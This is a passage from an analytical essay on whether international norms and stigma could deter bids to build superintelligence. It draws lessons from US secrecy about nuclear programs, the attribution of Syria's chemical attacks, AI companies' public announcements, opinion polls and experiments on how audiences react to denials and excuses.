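To find $\mu$, let $p$ be the chance that the violator had little to gain and therefore obeyed, and $q$ the chance that the enforcer could have forced a violator to give up. The onlooker hears nothing if the violator obeyed, or if it broke the rule and the enforcer was too weak to stop it. So

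$$\mu = \frac{(1-p)(1-q)}{p + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

In an invented example with $w = 10$, $g = 6$ and $d = 8$, an onlooker that knows its rival obeyed would gain 6 and lose 10 by breaking the rule, so it obeys. If it knows the rival cheated, it would gain 14, so it cheats too. With $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.5$, the enforcer's silence leads the onlooker to put the probability that the rival cheated at $\mu = 0.25$. The expected gain from breaking the rule is then $6 + 0.25 \times 8 = 8$, which is still less than 10, so the onlooker obeys and the enforcer has prevented a second violation.

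However, an onlooker that knows the enforcer sometimes hides violations will be less reassured when it hears of none. In this example, it breaks the rule once its suspicion that others are cheating passes one half, even if nobody has cheated. Carnegie and Carson accept that concealment can erode a set of rules in this way. They suggest that an international organization with less freedom to hide evidence might help, though it would also expose violations that nobody can reverse.

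The algebra covers only half of Carnegie and Carson's theory. For simplicity, they assume that the onlooker loses the same amount, $w$, by breaking the rule however many others have broken it. Under the pessimism mechanism, however, $w$ falls when the onlooker learns that many others have cheated. If that news cut $w$ from 10 to 5, the onlooker would cheat for its own gain of 6, even without a threat from a rival. Carnegie and Carson therefore have to rely on sociology and the historical record to support the pessimism mechanism.

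### What American officials hid

That record is largely declassified US documents about other countries' nuclear programs. Carnegie and Carson identify 13 cases since the late 1960s in which the United States knew more than most governments about a secret program. It hid what it knew in five: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In all five, officials thought the program was hard to reverse and likely to provoke imitation. In the other eight, at least one of these conditions was missing, and the United States shared its information. Carter's reluctance to identify who caused the 1979 flash fits the pattern, since Israel and South Africa were the main suspects.

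Israel is the best-documented case. By 1969 US officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, saw no way to make Israel disarm, and wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". Officials feared that Egypt and Syria would seek Soviet nuclear protection and later their own weapons, an example of the threat mechanism. They also worried about countries that Israel did not threaten. A State Department memo warned that a known Israeli bomb would make other capable countries more likely to build one and less likely to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 1969 Nixon and Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret.

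In 1975 American officials discovered South Korea's weapons program and feared that Japan and North Korea would react. They expected to stop it because South Korea depended on American trade, loans and military protection. The United States threatened to cut $225 million a year in military aid, consulted possible suppliers and leaked the story to newspapers. South Korea suspended the program in December 1976. American officials did not expect Brazil to yield, but they publicized its program anyway because they thought its neighbors were unlikely to follow.

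Carnegie and Carson argue that Washington was not simply protecting its friends, since neither India nor Iraq was an ally, though they concede that Pakistan's case has several possible explanations. They also argue that the United States was not only hiding its own failures, since it exposed Brazil and Argentina without expecting to stop them. These answers are reasonable, but the sample is small, and Carnegie and Carson themselves coded the likelihood of imitation, based on officials' own assessments.

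A bigger limitation is that the documents show what officials believed would happen, and the officials may have been wrong. In 1970 the New York Times reported that the US government assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the story, although an anonymous report is easier to ignore than an official announcement. A 1985 US intelligence assessment said the norm might become "psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken". That is plausible, but it is a guess by people who had reasons to approve of the secrecy.

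After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear program had advanced, and governments gave the International Atomic Energy Agency stronger powers to inspect. Carnegie and Carson think this change was probably due in part to fear that American secrecy had eroded the rules.

### Syria's denials and the fight over attribution

Videos showed the victims of chemical attacks in Syria, so the dispute was mostly over who was responsible. On 21 August 2013, days after a UN team had arrived to investigate earlier attacks, sarin-filled rockets hit the Damascus suburb of Ghouta. Western governments blamed Assad. His government denied involvement and accused the rebels, as L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* reports. President Obama threatened air strikes, but after the British Parliament voted against taking part, he sought approval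 from Congress. Russia and the United States then agreed that Syria would surrender its arsenal and join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned making, keeping and using such weapons since 1997.

Syria was not yet a member when the rockets landed, and the Geneva Protocol of 1925 did not expressly cover civil wars. Masterson (2021) therefore argues in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* that the outcry showed the norm reached further than the law.

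Reports of chlorine attacks in Syria began in 2014. Syria did not have to declare its chlorine, which has many commercial uses, but the treaty forbids using any chemical as a weapon. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sent a Fact-Finding Mission that could establish whether an attack had happened but could not assign blame. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run with the OPCW, to name those responsible. The following year the Mechanism attributed at least three attacks to the Syrian government and one to the Islamic State. It later blamed the government for the sarin that killed dozens of people at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. By that November, Russia had vetoed the renewal of the Mechanism's mandate three times, according to *The CWC at 25*, a 2023 history of the treaty, and the investigation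 closed.

Several governments then moved attribution to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. In June 2018 a special session of the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to let the organization identify perpetrators in Syria. Some of the 24 wanted to protect Assad, but Clingendael Spectator's *The OPCW and Chemical Weapons* (2020) describes other motives. India objected that the decision would give the organization's director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers". Some states thought the effort was circular because the gravest cases would go back to the paralyzed Security Council.

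The new Investigation and Identification Team, which is not a court, started work in June 2019. It names a perpetrator when there are "reasonable grounds", meaning enough information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that someone was involved.

Its first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. Al-Bab (2020) quotes the finding that on 30 March an Su-22 of the Syrian air force's 50th Brigade flew from Shayrat airbase and dropped a sarin bomb, affecting at least 60 people. A second report, in April 2021, covered a chlorine attack at Saraqib. *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018* (Asharq Al-Awsat) reports the foreign ministry's response that Syria "categorically denies" using poison gas there or anywhere else. That same month the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done so to any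 member. The third report, in 2023, found that a helicopter from an elite Syrian unit had dropped chlorine cylinders on two apartment buildings in Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people the team identified by name (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*).

Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new government opened the country to the investigators, the first time Syria had cooperated with them. In its fifth report, the OPCW (2026) found that an air force helicopter had dropped at least one chlorine cylinder near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in 2016, injuring 35 named people. The investigators also considered the old government's account of events but obtained no concrete information to support it.

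More evidence has come out since. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports the discovery of undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, and says Syria has given inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents. Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons locations. The OPCW suspects there were about 100 more, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

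Members restored those rights in July 2026. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under their supervision since 2014. By September the government was preparing the first court hearing for suspects linked to the program (CNA's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026)). On 24 November the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, commended Syria's cooperation, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim's *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (2026)).

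### Whether the taboo eroded

Masterson thinks the norm eroded. She judges a norm first by whether anyone uses the weapon, and then by how severely others respond. Syria kept using chlorine after joining the treaty, and governments condemned those attacks far less forcefully than they had condemned Ghouta. She also cites the killing of the North Korean leader's half-brother with a nerve agent in 2017 and the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in 2018. In 2025 the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* still described the ban as "eroding fast".

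Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, considers the kind of violation, other states' reactions, how well practice matches belief, and the health of the institutions, and concludes that the norm is not eroding overall. In 2017 he had noted that every accused party, even the Islamic State, had denied using chemical weapons, and that few others were waiting to use them. The growth of institutions also supports his view. *The CWC at 25* argues that Syria's attacks led members to add a new norm of attribution to the treaty. After someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 45 states formally asked Russia for an explanation, and 55 later repeated the request.

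Much of this dispute is about measurement, since Masterson gives more weight to the attacks and Price to how people talked and acted afterwards. Price has the better case that the norm survived, because no government defended chemical warfare and the reaction was much stronger than it had been to Iraq's far more extensive use of gas in the 1980s. But his standard is generous. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* (E-International Relations, 2016) lists setbacks that commentators thought the norm had already withstood: the strikes after Ghouta had never come, the Security Council had not agreed on how to assign blame for that attack, and prosecutions looked unlikely. If the norm passes all of these tests, the tests may be too easy. Evidence against Price would be a government using chemical weapons and openly defending it, or their use spreading to other wars.

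Syria is also a poor example of a hidden violation. The dead and injured were visible, and dropping a sarin bomb on a town is plainly intentional. Of the three conditions, only attribution was in serious doubt. Russia used vetoes and a long public campaign to keep it in doubt, which suggests that Moscow thought agreement on who was responsible would be damaging. This supports the view that attribution matters. Carnegie and Carson provide better evidence on violations that almost nobody knew about, and it shows a norm surviving because there was no public violator to condemn.

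### A surviving norm and a stigmatized violator

Assad's government suffered less than the norm's survival might suggest. Some states imposed sanctions, and the United States launched air strikes in 2017 and 2018. But Russia continued to protect him, and Syria did not lose its votes at the OPCW until nearly eight years after Ghouta. Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) calls that penalty largely symbolic. The fullest evidence emerged after rebels had driven Assad out. Members then restored the votes to a government that blamed its predecessor, so the stigma stayed with Assad rather than with Syria. Price's argument explains how the norm could survive despite this, but it does not show that a ruler in Assad's position in 2013 would have expected enough stigma to be deterred.

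The survival of the norm against chemical weapons is very valuable. Even if it failed to stop one government, it can still restrain others in later wars, whether or not Assad felt disgraced. After an irreversible act, there may be no later chance for a norm to restrain anyone. If a successful bid for superintelligence permanently changed who held power, or ended in a disaster nobody could undo, it would matter little that the winner had acknowledged the rule by lying about breaking it.

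Suppose ten developers could each make such a bid, and that each has a 5 percent chance of breaking the rule in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

This norm would fail within a few years if only 95 percent of people kept it, though that rate would usually count as a success. A norm against an irreversible act has to work beforehand, either because would-be violators expect stigma or because they share the norm. A denial after the fact is weak evidence that they did either.

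That overstates the contrast a little, since a bid for superintelligence takes time and may fail. If it fails, a norm that survived the attempt could discourage the next one. If others discover the project while they can still stop it, publicity is the better choice under Carnegie and Carson's model, as it was for South Korea. Their case for silence is also weaker for superintelligence. The enforcer keeps quiet because one violator is better than several, which made sense to American officials considering a Middle East with one nuclear power instead of three. But if the first superintelligence did most of the harm, hiding it to prevent a second would do little good. The threat mechanism would still be dangerous earlier, when news of a rival's secret project might push other states to start their own.

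### A norm that does not exist yet

Price assumes that people already regard the act as shameful. Syria denied using sarin because nearly a century of law and public revulsion had made using it impossible to defend. A developer seeking superintelligence has less reason to lie while the rule against doing so is only proposed, and the developer's openness would show only that the norm is weak or absent.

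Carnegie and Carson note that norms may be most fragile when they are young. This was part of the American reasoning about Israel, whose bomb came just as governments were deciding whether to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the same logic, early publicity about bids for superintelligence could do harm by suggesting that everyone who can afford to make a bid is already making one. But publicity about a violation can also strengthen a norm, as it did with chemical weapons. Governments largely ignored Iraq's gas attacks at the time, but Price credits the experience with helping to bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The attacks helped to build the norm because people eventually learned of them and decided that they must not happen again.

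Iraq's victims were also visible, whereas a training run leaves behind a file of numbers. Campaigners for a norm against superintelligence would have to persuade people that producing such a file is wrong even before it has hurt anyone. If laboratories that faced no legal penalty began to deny that their largest runs had anything to do with superintelligence, that would suggest the persuasion was working, whether or not the denials were true.

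## The view that bids for superintelligence are already open enough to condemn

Several leading laboratories have announced that they are trying to build superintelligence, though a laboratory could also try in secret. To mark OpenAI's tenth anniversary, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "in ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence". People who hold the third view think such remarks settle most of the worry about hidden violations, since they reveal OpenAI's aim without any need for surveillance. They think bids for superintelligence go uncondemned because too few people consider them wrong.

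### What the developers announce

OpenAI has also described its route. According to TechRadar, in June 2026 it named three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy, and a personal AGI (artificial general intelligence) for everyone on Earth. AGI usually means AI that can do most mental work about as well as a person. OpenAI expected AI to be doing a significant portion of its research by March 2028.

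Other firms are open about their teams and data centers. In 2025 Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicized the giant data centers he was building for it, Prometheus and Hyperion. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team the same year. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left and named his next company Safe Superintelligence. Even remarks meant for employees become public. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Altman had told his staff about three proposals for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning its rivals' AI chips.

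The US government is just as frank. On the homepage of *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, an official website, it says of the race for "Super Intelligence", "We intend to win it".

Chinese companies have been more forthcoming about their goals than the state has been. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a stage on the way to superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described AGI as his company's goal. The "AI Plus" plan that the State Council issued in August 2025 is mostly about spreading AI through industry, science and public services, and it sets adoption targets. Someone who judged governments by their announcements would therefore blame Washington more than Beijing. That may be fair, or it may only reflect how the two governments talk about AI.

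### A label that now covers everything

The American announcements have become harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government use (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). Officials took up the new term quickly. When a reporter asked in November whether AI might have caused a failure that had grounded every flight in the country, the homeland security secretary first corrected the wording: "We call it 'SI' around here, remember" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026).

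Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) points out that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The government now also applies it to lessons for schoolchildren. Stigma begins when people identify a difference and label it, and this label no longer distinguishes much. In the new sense, a company that admits to building "super intelligence" is only admitting that it builds software. Politico, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), called the order an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". Whatever the motive, campaigners now have to explain which superintelligence they mean. They still can, because the companies mostly still use the word in its older sense.

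### What is missing if the act is declared

The view can be put in terms of the earlier formula, which multiplied the chances that others see an act, attribute it correctly and judge it deliberate by $C$, the cost of full condemnation. For an announced bid, suppose the chances are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95, but so few people object that $C$ is 10 instead of 100. These numbers are again invented. The expected stigma is

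$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \times 10 \approx 8.$$

The secret training run had a penalty of 9 in a world that strongly condemned it. That is about as small as the announced bid's penalty of 8, but the two need different remedies. Perfect surveillance would raise the announced bid's penalty only to 10, whereas persuading people that the act is wrong could raise it to 81.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, wants to persuade people to morally condemn those building superintelligence, because he sees no prospect of strongly enforced limits on it otherwise. He argues that regulation ultimately depends on force. Police officers or soldiers may have to shut down a laboratory whose owners are rich and determined, and Miller thinks they will refuse unless they already believe the rule is morally right. His precedents include slavery, landmines, and chemical and biological weapons,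 which people came to regard as shameful as well as illegal.

Miller also thinks stigma could work without police enforcement. AI researchers are used to prestige, have little experience of being disliked, and could earn a good living in cybersecurity or video games instead. Investors who already avoid tobacco and gambling could avoid AI too.

His claim about enforcement is too strong, since officials enforce tax codes and planning rules that nobody regards as moral matters. It is more plausible when the target is a company that the public admires or that a government considers a national asset. Most of his precedents are also successful campaigns. The American temperance movement condemned drinking and won a constitutional ban in 1919, but the ban was repealed in 1933.

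People might also direct their anger at something other than bids for superintelligence. In 2023 Miller predicted a backlash set off by job losses, sexual uses of AI and violence. One reader replied that these are mostly abuses of limited systems and that the greatest danger lies elsewhere. A public that hated fake pornography might demand a ban on it and ignore the largest training runs.

### The October 2025 statement

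Miller believes a majority already has serious concerns about AI but doesn't know it is a majority. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* was meant to address the same problem and "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in". It relies on AI companies' candor, because its preamble cites their "stated goal" of building superintelligence within a decade.

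Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the prince and his wife among the first signatories, alongside Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The AI Safety Newsletter also counted five Nobel laureates, as well as religious leaders, and reported more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch. The statement's own page later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the total passed 100,000 before the end of 2025.

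For stigma, the variety of signatories matters more than their number. If only one party condemns an act, the accused can dismiss the condemnation as politics, which is harder when Bannon and a Nobel laureate agree. But the signatories asked for a prohibition, and a person can want one without thinking less of the engineers who would lose their jobs.

Des Browne, a former British defense secretary who signed the statement, goes further. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he accuses the industry of "gambling with humanity's future." He considers the threat comparable in scale to nuclear war, and wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

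### What voters object to

Polls suggest that many more people share the signatories' concerns, though the answers depend heavily on the question. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports a Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered US voters in late September. Fifty-eight percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the pollster defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion.

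Opposition is greater when the question includes a condition. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control, and 8 percent disagreed. In an earlier survey, Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 1,509 adults read that some experts had proposed a temporary pause, until stronger regulations are in place, on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks. Sixty-seven percent favored the idea and 16 percent opposed it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition, found in a 2025 poll that 5 percent of American adults wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible".

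However, support for a ban depends on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute asked respondents about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. The institute interprets the first result as a rejection of no regulation more than a call for prohibition, which seems right. Two polls from September 2026 fit this interpretation. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports broad support for the proposed US ban, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* finds that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

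The nuclear taboo forbids any use of the weapons in war, even a strike that is promised to be safe and well supervised. Most of the voters polled about AI take a more conditional view, objecting to building superintelligence before someone has shown that people can control it. A developer can answer that it is working on control and will not proceed without it. OpenAI has already moved towards that answer. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026 by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Someone who accepts that answer could know exactly what OpenAI is doing and still see nothing to condemn.

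Respondents were also asked what companies should be allowed to do, not whether they would think badly of a neighbor who worked at one of the companies or refuse to buy its products. All the respondents are American, so their answers tell us little about whether people in China or the Gulf states would join in the condemnation.

### Whether an announcement is a violation

Skeptics reply that announcing a goal is easy. Founders make extravagant promises to attract investors and engineers, and a company that says it will build superintelligence may be no closer to doing so than a rival that says nothing. The announcement also doesn't violate a rule that limits compute or forbids certain abilities.

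A company's announcement that it is seeking superintelligence counts for more under the broadest kind of rule, which would forbid the pursuit entirely. Criminal law treats attempts similarly. Telling friends that you plan to burgle a house is usually not a crime, but if the police find you at the back door with a crowbar, what you told your friends helps show why you were there. An AI company's data center and researchers are comparable to the crowbar, and its announcement is evidence of intent, which is otherwise harder to establish than observability or attribution. No rule forbids seeking superintelligence yet, so the announcement is currently evidence of legal conduct.

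### Candor under pressure

A harder problem is that the openness may not last. Companies talk about superintelligence partly because it brings them money and staff and has so far done them little harm. They could stop if condemnation made this talk damaging to them.

The formula can show when. Let $b$ be what a developer gains by being open. Let $s_o$ be the combined chance that an open project is seen, attributed and judged deliberate, and $s_h$ the same chance for a hidden one. An open developer expects to lose $s_o C$ to stigma. A hidden one loses $b + s_h C$, because it gives up the gains from openness. It will hide when

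$$(s_o - s_h)\,C > b.$$

The values in the two earlier examples were 0.81 for the open project and 0.09 for the hidden one. If openness is worth 20, the developer hides once $C$ passes about 28, and the stigma it expects drops from about 22 points to 2.5. Even if $C$ then climbs to 100, the expected stigma is only 9, so harsher public opinion can leave a violator facing less condemnation than milder opinion did.

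The violator is still worse off, because at $C = 100$ it loses the 9 plus the 20 it used to gain from openness. In this model, its total loss never falls as condemnation grows. A company that cannot advertise its purpose will struggle to hire the best people or raise tens of billions of dollars, which is much of what Miller hopes for. Its silence mainly hurts outsiders, who no longer know what it is doing.

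Human gene editing supports both halves of the argument. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists it among the valuable technologies that countries have barely pursued, without any explicit agreement, even though it could make them more competitive. In 2018 the public learned that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had edited the embryos of twin girls and kept the work from them. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. He had known that his work would be controversial, which gave him a reason to hide it, but the field as a whole still held back.

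There is less evidence about AI companies, since nobody has yet stigmatized them enough to test how they would react. They have already softened their language, though. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes principles, published that April, that put less weight on AGI than the company's 2018 charter did. Browne says the heads of AI companies used to acknowledge the risk of extinction openly but now prefer to "cloud the issue" in the hope of avoiding regulation. OpenAI may just have changed its mind, and it still uses the word "superintelligence". But if mild criticism is already making companies more careful about what they say, strong condemnation would probably make them even more careful.

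Condemnation could also fall on the wrong companies. If two firms run identical data centers, and one says it is pursuing superintelligence while the other says it makes office software, critics will go after the first. Grace relays a version of this objection from the blogger Scott Alexander, who argues that criticism from people worried about safety would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies, and the reckless ones would get there first. Campaigners can reasonably answer that they should condemn companies for building superintelligence rather than for talking about it, and should treat silence from the owner of an enormous data center as suspicious. But this answer gives up much of the view's appeal, which was that companies' own announcements showed what they were building. Condemning a silent company would require independent evidence.

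### Disagreement about the act itself

Many people also believe that building such systems would do great good. Altman and Brockman point to faster scientific discovery and new medical treatments. One of Miller's critics compared advanced AI to a nuclear weapon that spits out gold until it grows too large. Miller replies that the benefits of AGI are speculative, and that a stigma also changes people's beliefs about benefits. He is right that opinion can shift, but AI can have grateful users, which poison gas never had, and it will be hard to persuade a patient who owes her recovery to an AI-designed drug that the next, more capable model is shameful.

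Some governments would celebrate a bid for superintelligence. Cuba came to treat its stigma as a source of pride after the United States imposed it. The US government already presents the pursuit of superintelligence as a national achievement, though no group of states has yet agreed to condemn it. If other countries did condemn it, many Americans might take the criticism as a sign that they were winning.

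## Whether audiences punish less when guilt is uncertain or excused

A government accused of making a forbidden bid for superintelligence could deny it, criticize the rule, or say that a rival had left it no choice. Political scientists have tested how members of the public and officials react to replies like these, using fictional scenarios about invasions, repression and attacks on ships.

### Three ways to answer an accusation

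In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) had about 2,800 Americans read two news reports, set five years in the future, about an unnamed foreign country. In one, its troops might have invaded a neighbor, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, its government was allegedly rounding up opposition members, and dozens had died.

Each respondent then read a randomly chosen reply from the government, which in the control group declined to comment. In the invasion story, a government that denied the charge blamed separatists in the neighboring country. A government that attacked the rule admitted the invasion but called the traditional limits on military force obsolete. A government that offered an excuse also admitted the invasion but said it was defending itself against countries that harbor terrorists. Some respondents also read a rebuttal from a UN expert body. Everyone then rated four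 punishments, ranging from a public demand that the government stop to economic penalties, and Morse and Pratt combined the ratings into one index.

The denial lowered willingness to punish by 0.16 on this index, a fifth of a standard deviation, and the excuse lowered it by 0.28. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, a typical respondent who read the denial was about as punitive as someone at the 42nd percentile of the control group, and one who read the excuse was at about the 36th. These shifts are modest, but the effect of the excuse was more than three times that of whether the country was a democracy, and about one and a half times that of its record of obeying international law. Attacking the rule had no clear effect.

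The denial made people less certain that the government was guilty but no less outraged by what had happened, while the excuse reduced their outrage but not their certainty. In the earlier formula for expected stigma, a denial therefore lowers the chance of attribution, while an excuse lowers $C$, the cost of full condemnation, and does not change the three probabilities. A government that offers an excuse admits that the act took place, that it was responsible and that it acted on purpose, yet it faces less punishment than one that says nothing.

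The results also suggest that audiences can be willing to punish without being certain of guilt. Most of the willingness to punish remained after the denial, even though respondents had read only that troops "may have invaded".

UN experts answered the denial by saying that physical evidence and eyewitnesses confirmed the invasion. Morse and Pratt say this fully neutralized the denial, whereas the UN's rebuttal of the excuse reversed only 0.1 of the 0.28 drop. But the article reports a gain of just 0.045 against the denial, which would leave most of the 0.16 drop in place. That figure is probably a mistake, because the article reports stronger statistical support for it than for the much larger gain against the excuse. It may be the gap that remained after the rebuttal.

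Evidence therefore seems to work better against a denial ("we did not do it") than against an excuse ("we had to"). Morse and Pratt suggest that Americans may trust the UN more on facts than on morals, or that people change their minds more easily about facts. The wording of the rebuttals may also have contributed. The experts who responded to the excuse said that fear of terrorism did not justify an invasion, but they did not dispute that the neighbor harbored terrorists. Evidence that the neighbor harbored none might have worked better, but the experiment did not test that.

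Morse and Pratt repeated the study with 285 foreign-policy officials, whom they recruited by messaging about 22,000 people on LinkedIn. More than half were American. Overall, the officials responded much like the public, but they seemed to split by country. Among officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain, the excuse lowered willingness to punish by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation, while the denial had no clear effect. Among officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria, the denial lowered willingness to punish and the excuse did not. The samples were small and the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant, so the split could be chance. If it is real, an accused government would have trouble exploiting it, because it could hardly tell one group of countries that it had no choice and the other that it had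 done nothing.

### How much evidence a denial can survive

A denial can reduce public support for retaliation even when it is barely credible. Bloch and McManus (2024), in *Denying the Obvious*, told Americans that Iranian ships had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Independent observers said the ships looked Iranian. Half the respondents read that Iran claimed responsibility, and half read that it denied any involvement. The denial cut support for escalation by nearly 14 points on a 100-point scale. When the suspect was Qatar, a friendlier country, the reduction was about one and a half times as large.

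In a third version, the evidence against Iran was overwhelming. Sailors had identified the ships, the US government had released satellite images, and other governments and journalists had traced the order to Iran's leaders. The denial now had less than a quarter of its original effect, and what remained was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. This is largely the result advocates of monitoring would hope for, although some respondents still doubted that Iran was responsible. By this measure, Syria's denials should have lost most of their effect once inspectors had reported, at least among people who trusted the inspectors. The public evidence for China's alleged nuclear test in 2020 is much weaker, so that case is closer to the version in which denial worked well.

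Bloch and McManus may have found a larger effect partly because they compared denial with an open boast, whereas Morse and Pratt compared it with silence. A country that boasts of sinking another's ships is daring it to respond, and Bloch and McManus found that a denial also helped by making Americans less worried about their country's reputation. That worry is less relevant to stigma, which depends on bystanders as well as victims. An earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon, which Bloch and McManus cite, found no significant difference in support for attacking Russia whether it admitted or denied causing an explosion at a NATO base.

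Cyberattacks are a closer parallel to a secret training run. Both happen inside computers, and most people have to rely on experts to tell them what took place. In *Responding to Uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, the damage, how long attribution took and how certain it was. Delay and uncertainty both reduced support for retaliation. They had a similar effect when the attack was physical, so people seem to have been reacting to the secrecy rather than to the use of computers. A training run may therefore be harder to condemn if it is discovered only after the model is finished.

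The amount of damage made no difference in that experiment, but other studies have found that it matters. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* showed 2,028 people television reports of attacks in the United States, Britain and Israel, and found strong support for retaliation only when the cyberattack had killed someone. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (2023) found that Americans became more willing to escalate as deaths and economic losses rose. If these studies are right, a breach that has not yet hurt anyone will provoke a weak response even when the culprit is known.

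People also fill gaps in the evidence with what they already think of the suspect. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) describes another survey, in which a typical question asked Americans to compare an attack that intelligence sources were 70 percent sure came from China with one the sources were 40 percent sure came from Britain. The resulting paper, *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024), found that under uncertainty respondents relied on their political views of the suspected country. The same ambiguous power readings from a data center might therefore convince an American audience of China's guilt but not a Chinese one.

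A study of 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests that doubt may not always reduce punishment. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) described an attack on American troops in Somalia. The attack was either armed or digital, and it came from Iran's army, from insurgents Iran sponsored, or from insurgents with no stated sponsor. About 41 percent of the cadets wanted to escalate after a cyberattack and 5 percent after an armed one. Part of that gap comes from how escalation was defined, because a cadet responding to an armed attack by Iran's army has little room to go further. Sukin and Hedgecock show that the answers were not random, but that doesn't entirely resolve this problem.

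The cadets' choice of target is the more useful finding for stigma. When Iran's army attacked, 27 percent chose an armed strike on Iran. When insurgents sponsored by Iran attacked, only 7 percent did, although most of the cadets in that group thought the insurgents' ties to Iran were strong. One cadet worried that the United States could not prove the link and would look "in the wrong" if it struck Iran. This cadet wanted evidence that other people would accept, not just private confidence.

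### Belief, outcome and the reasons people give

Experiments on how people judge one another help separate observability, attribution and intent. People also seem to hold governments to the standards they apply to individuals. *Just business?*, which draws on four surveys, found that Americans and Russians judge states' behavior in moral terms.

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine, while the other kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison. Their behavior seems equally wrong, yet few people would give them the same sentence. To find out why, Cushman wrote stories that varied whether a character expected to cause harm, wanted to cause it, and actually caused it. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Volunteers used a seven-point scale to rate how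 wrong the act was, or how much blame or punishment the character deserved. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.

| Judgment | Expected harm | Wanted harm | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

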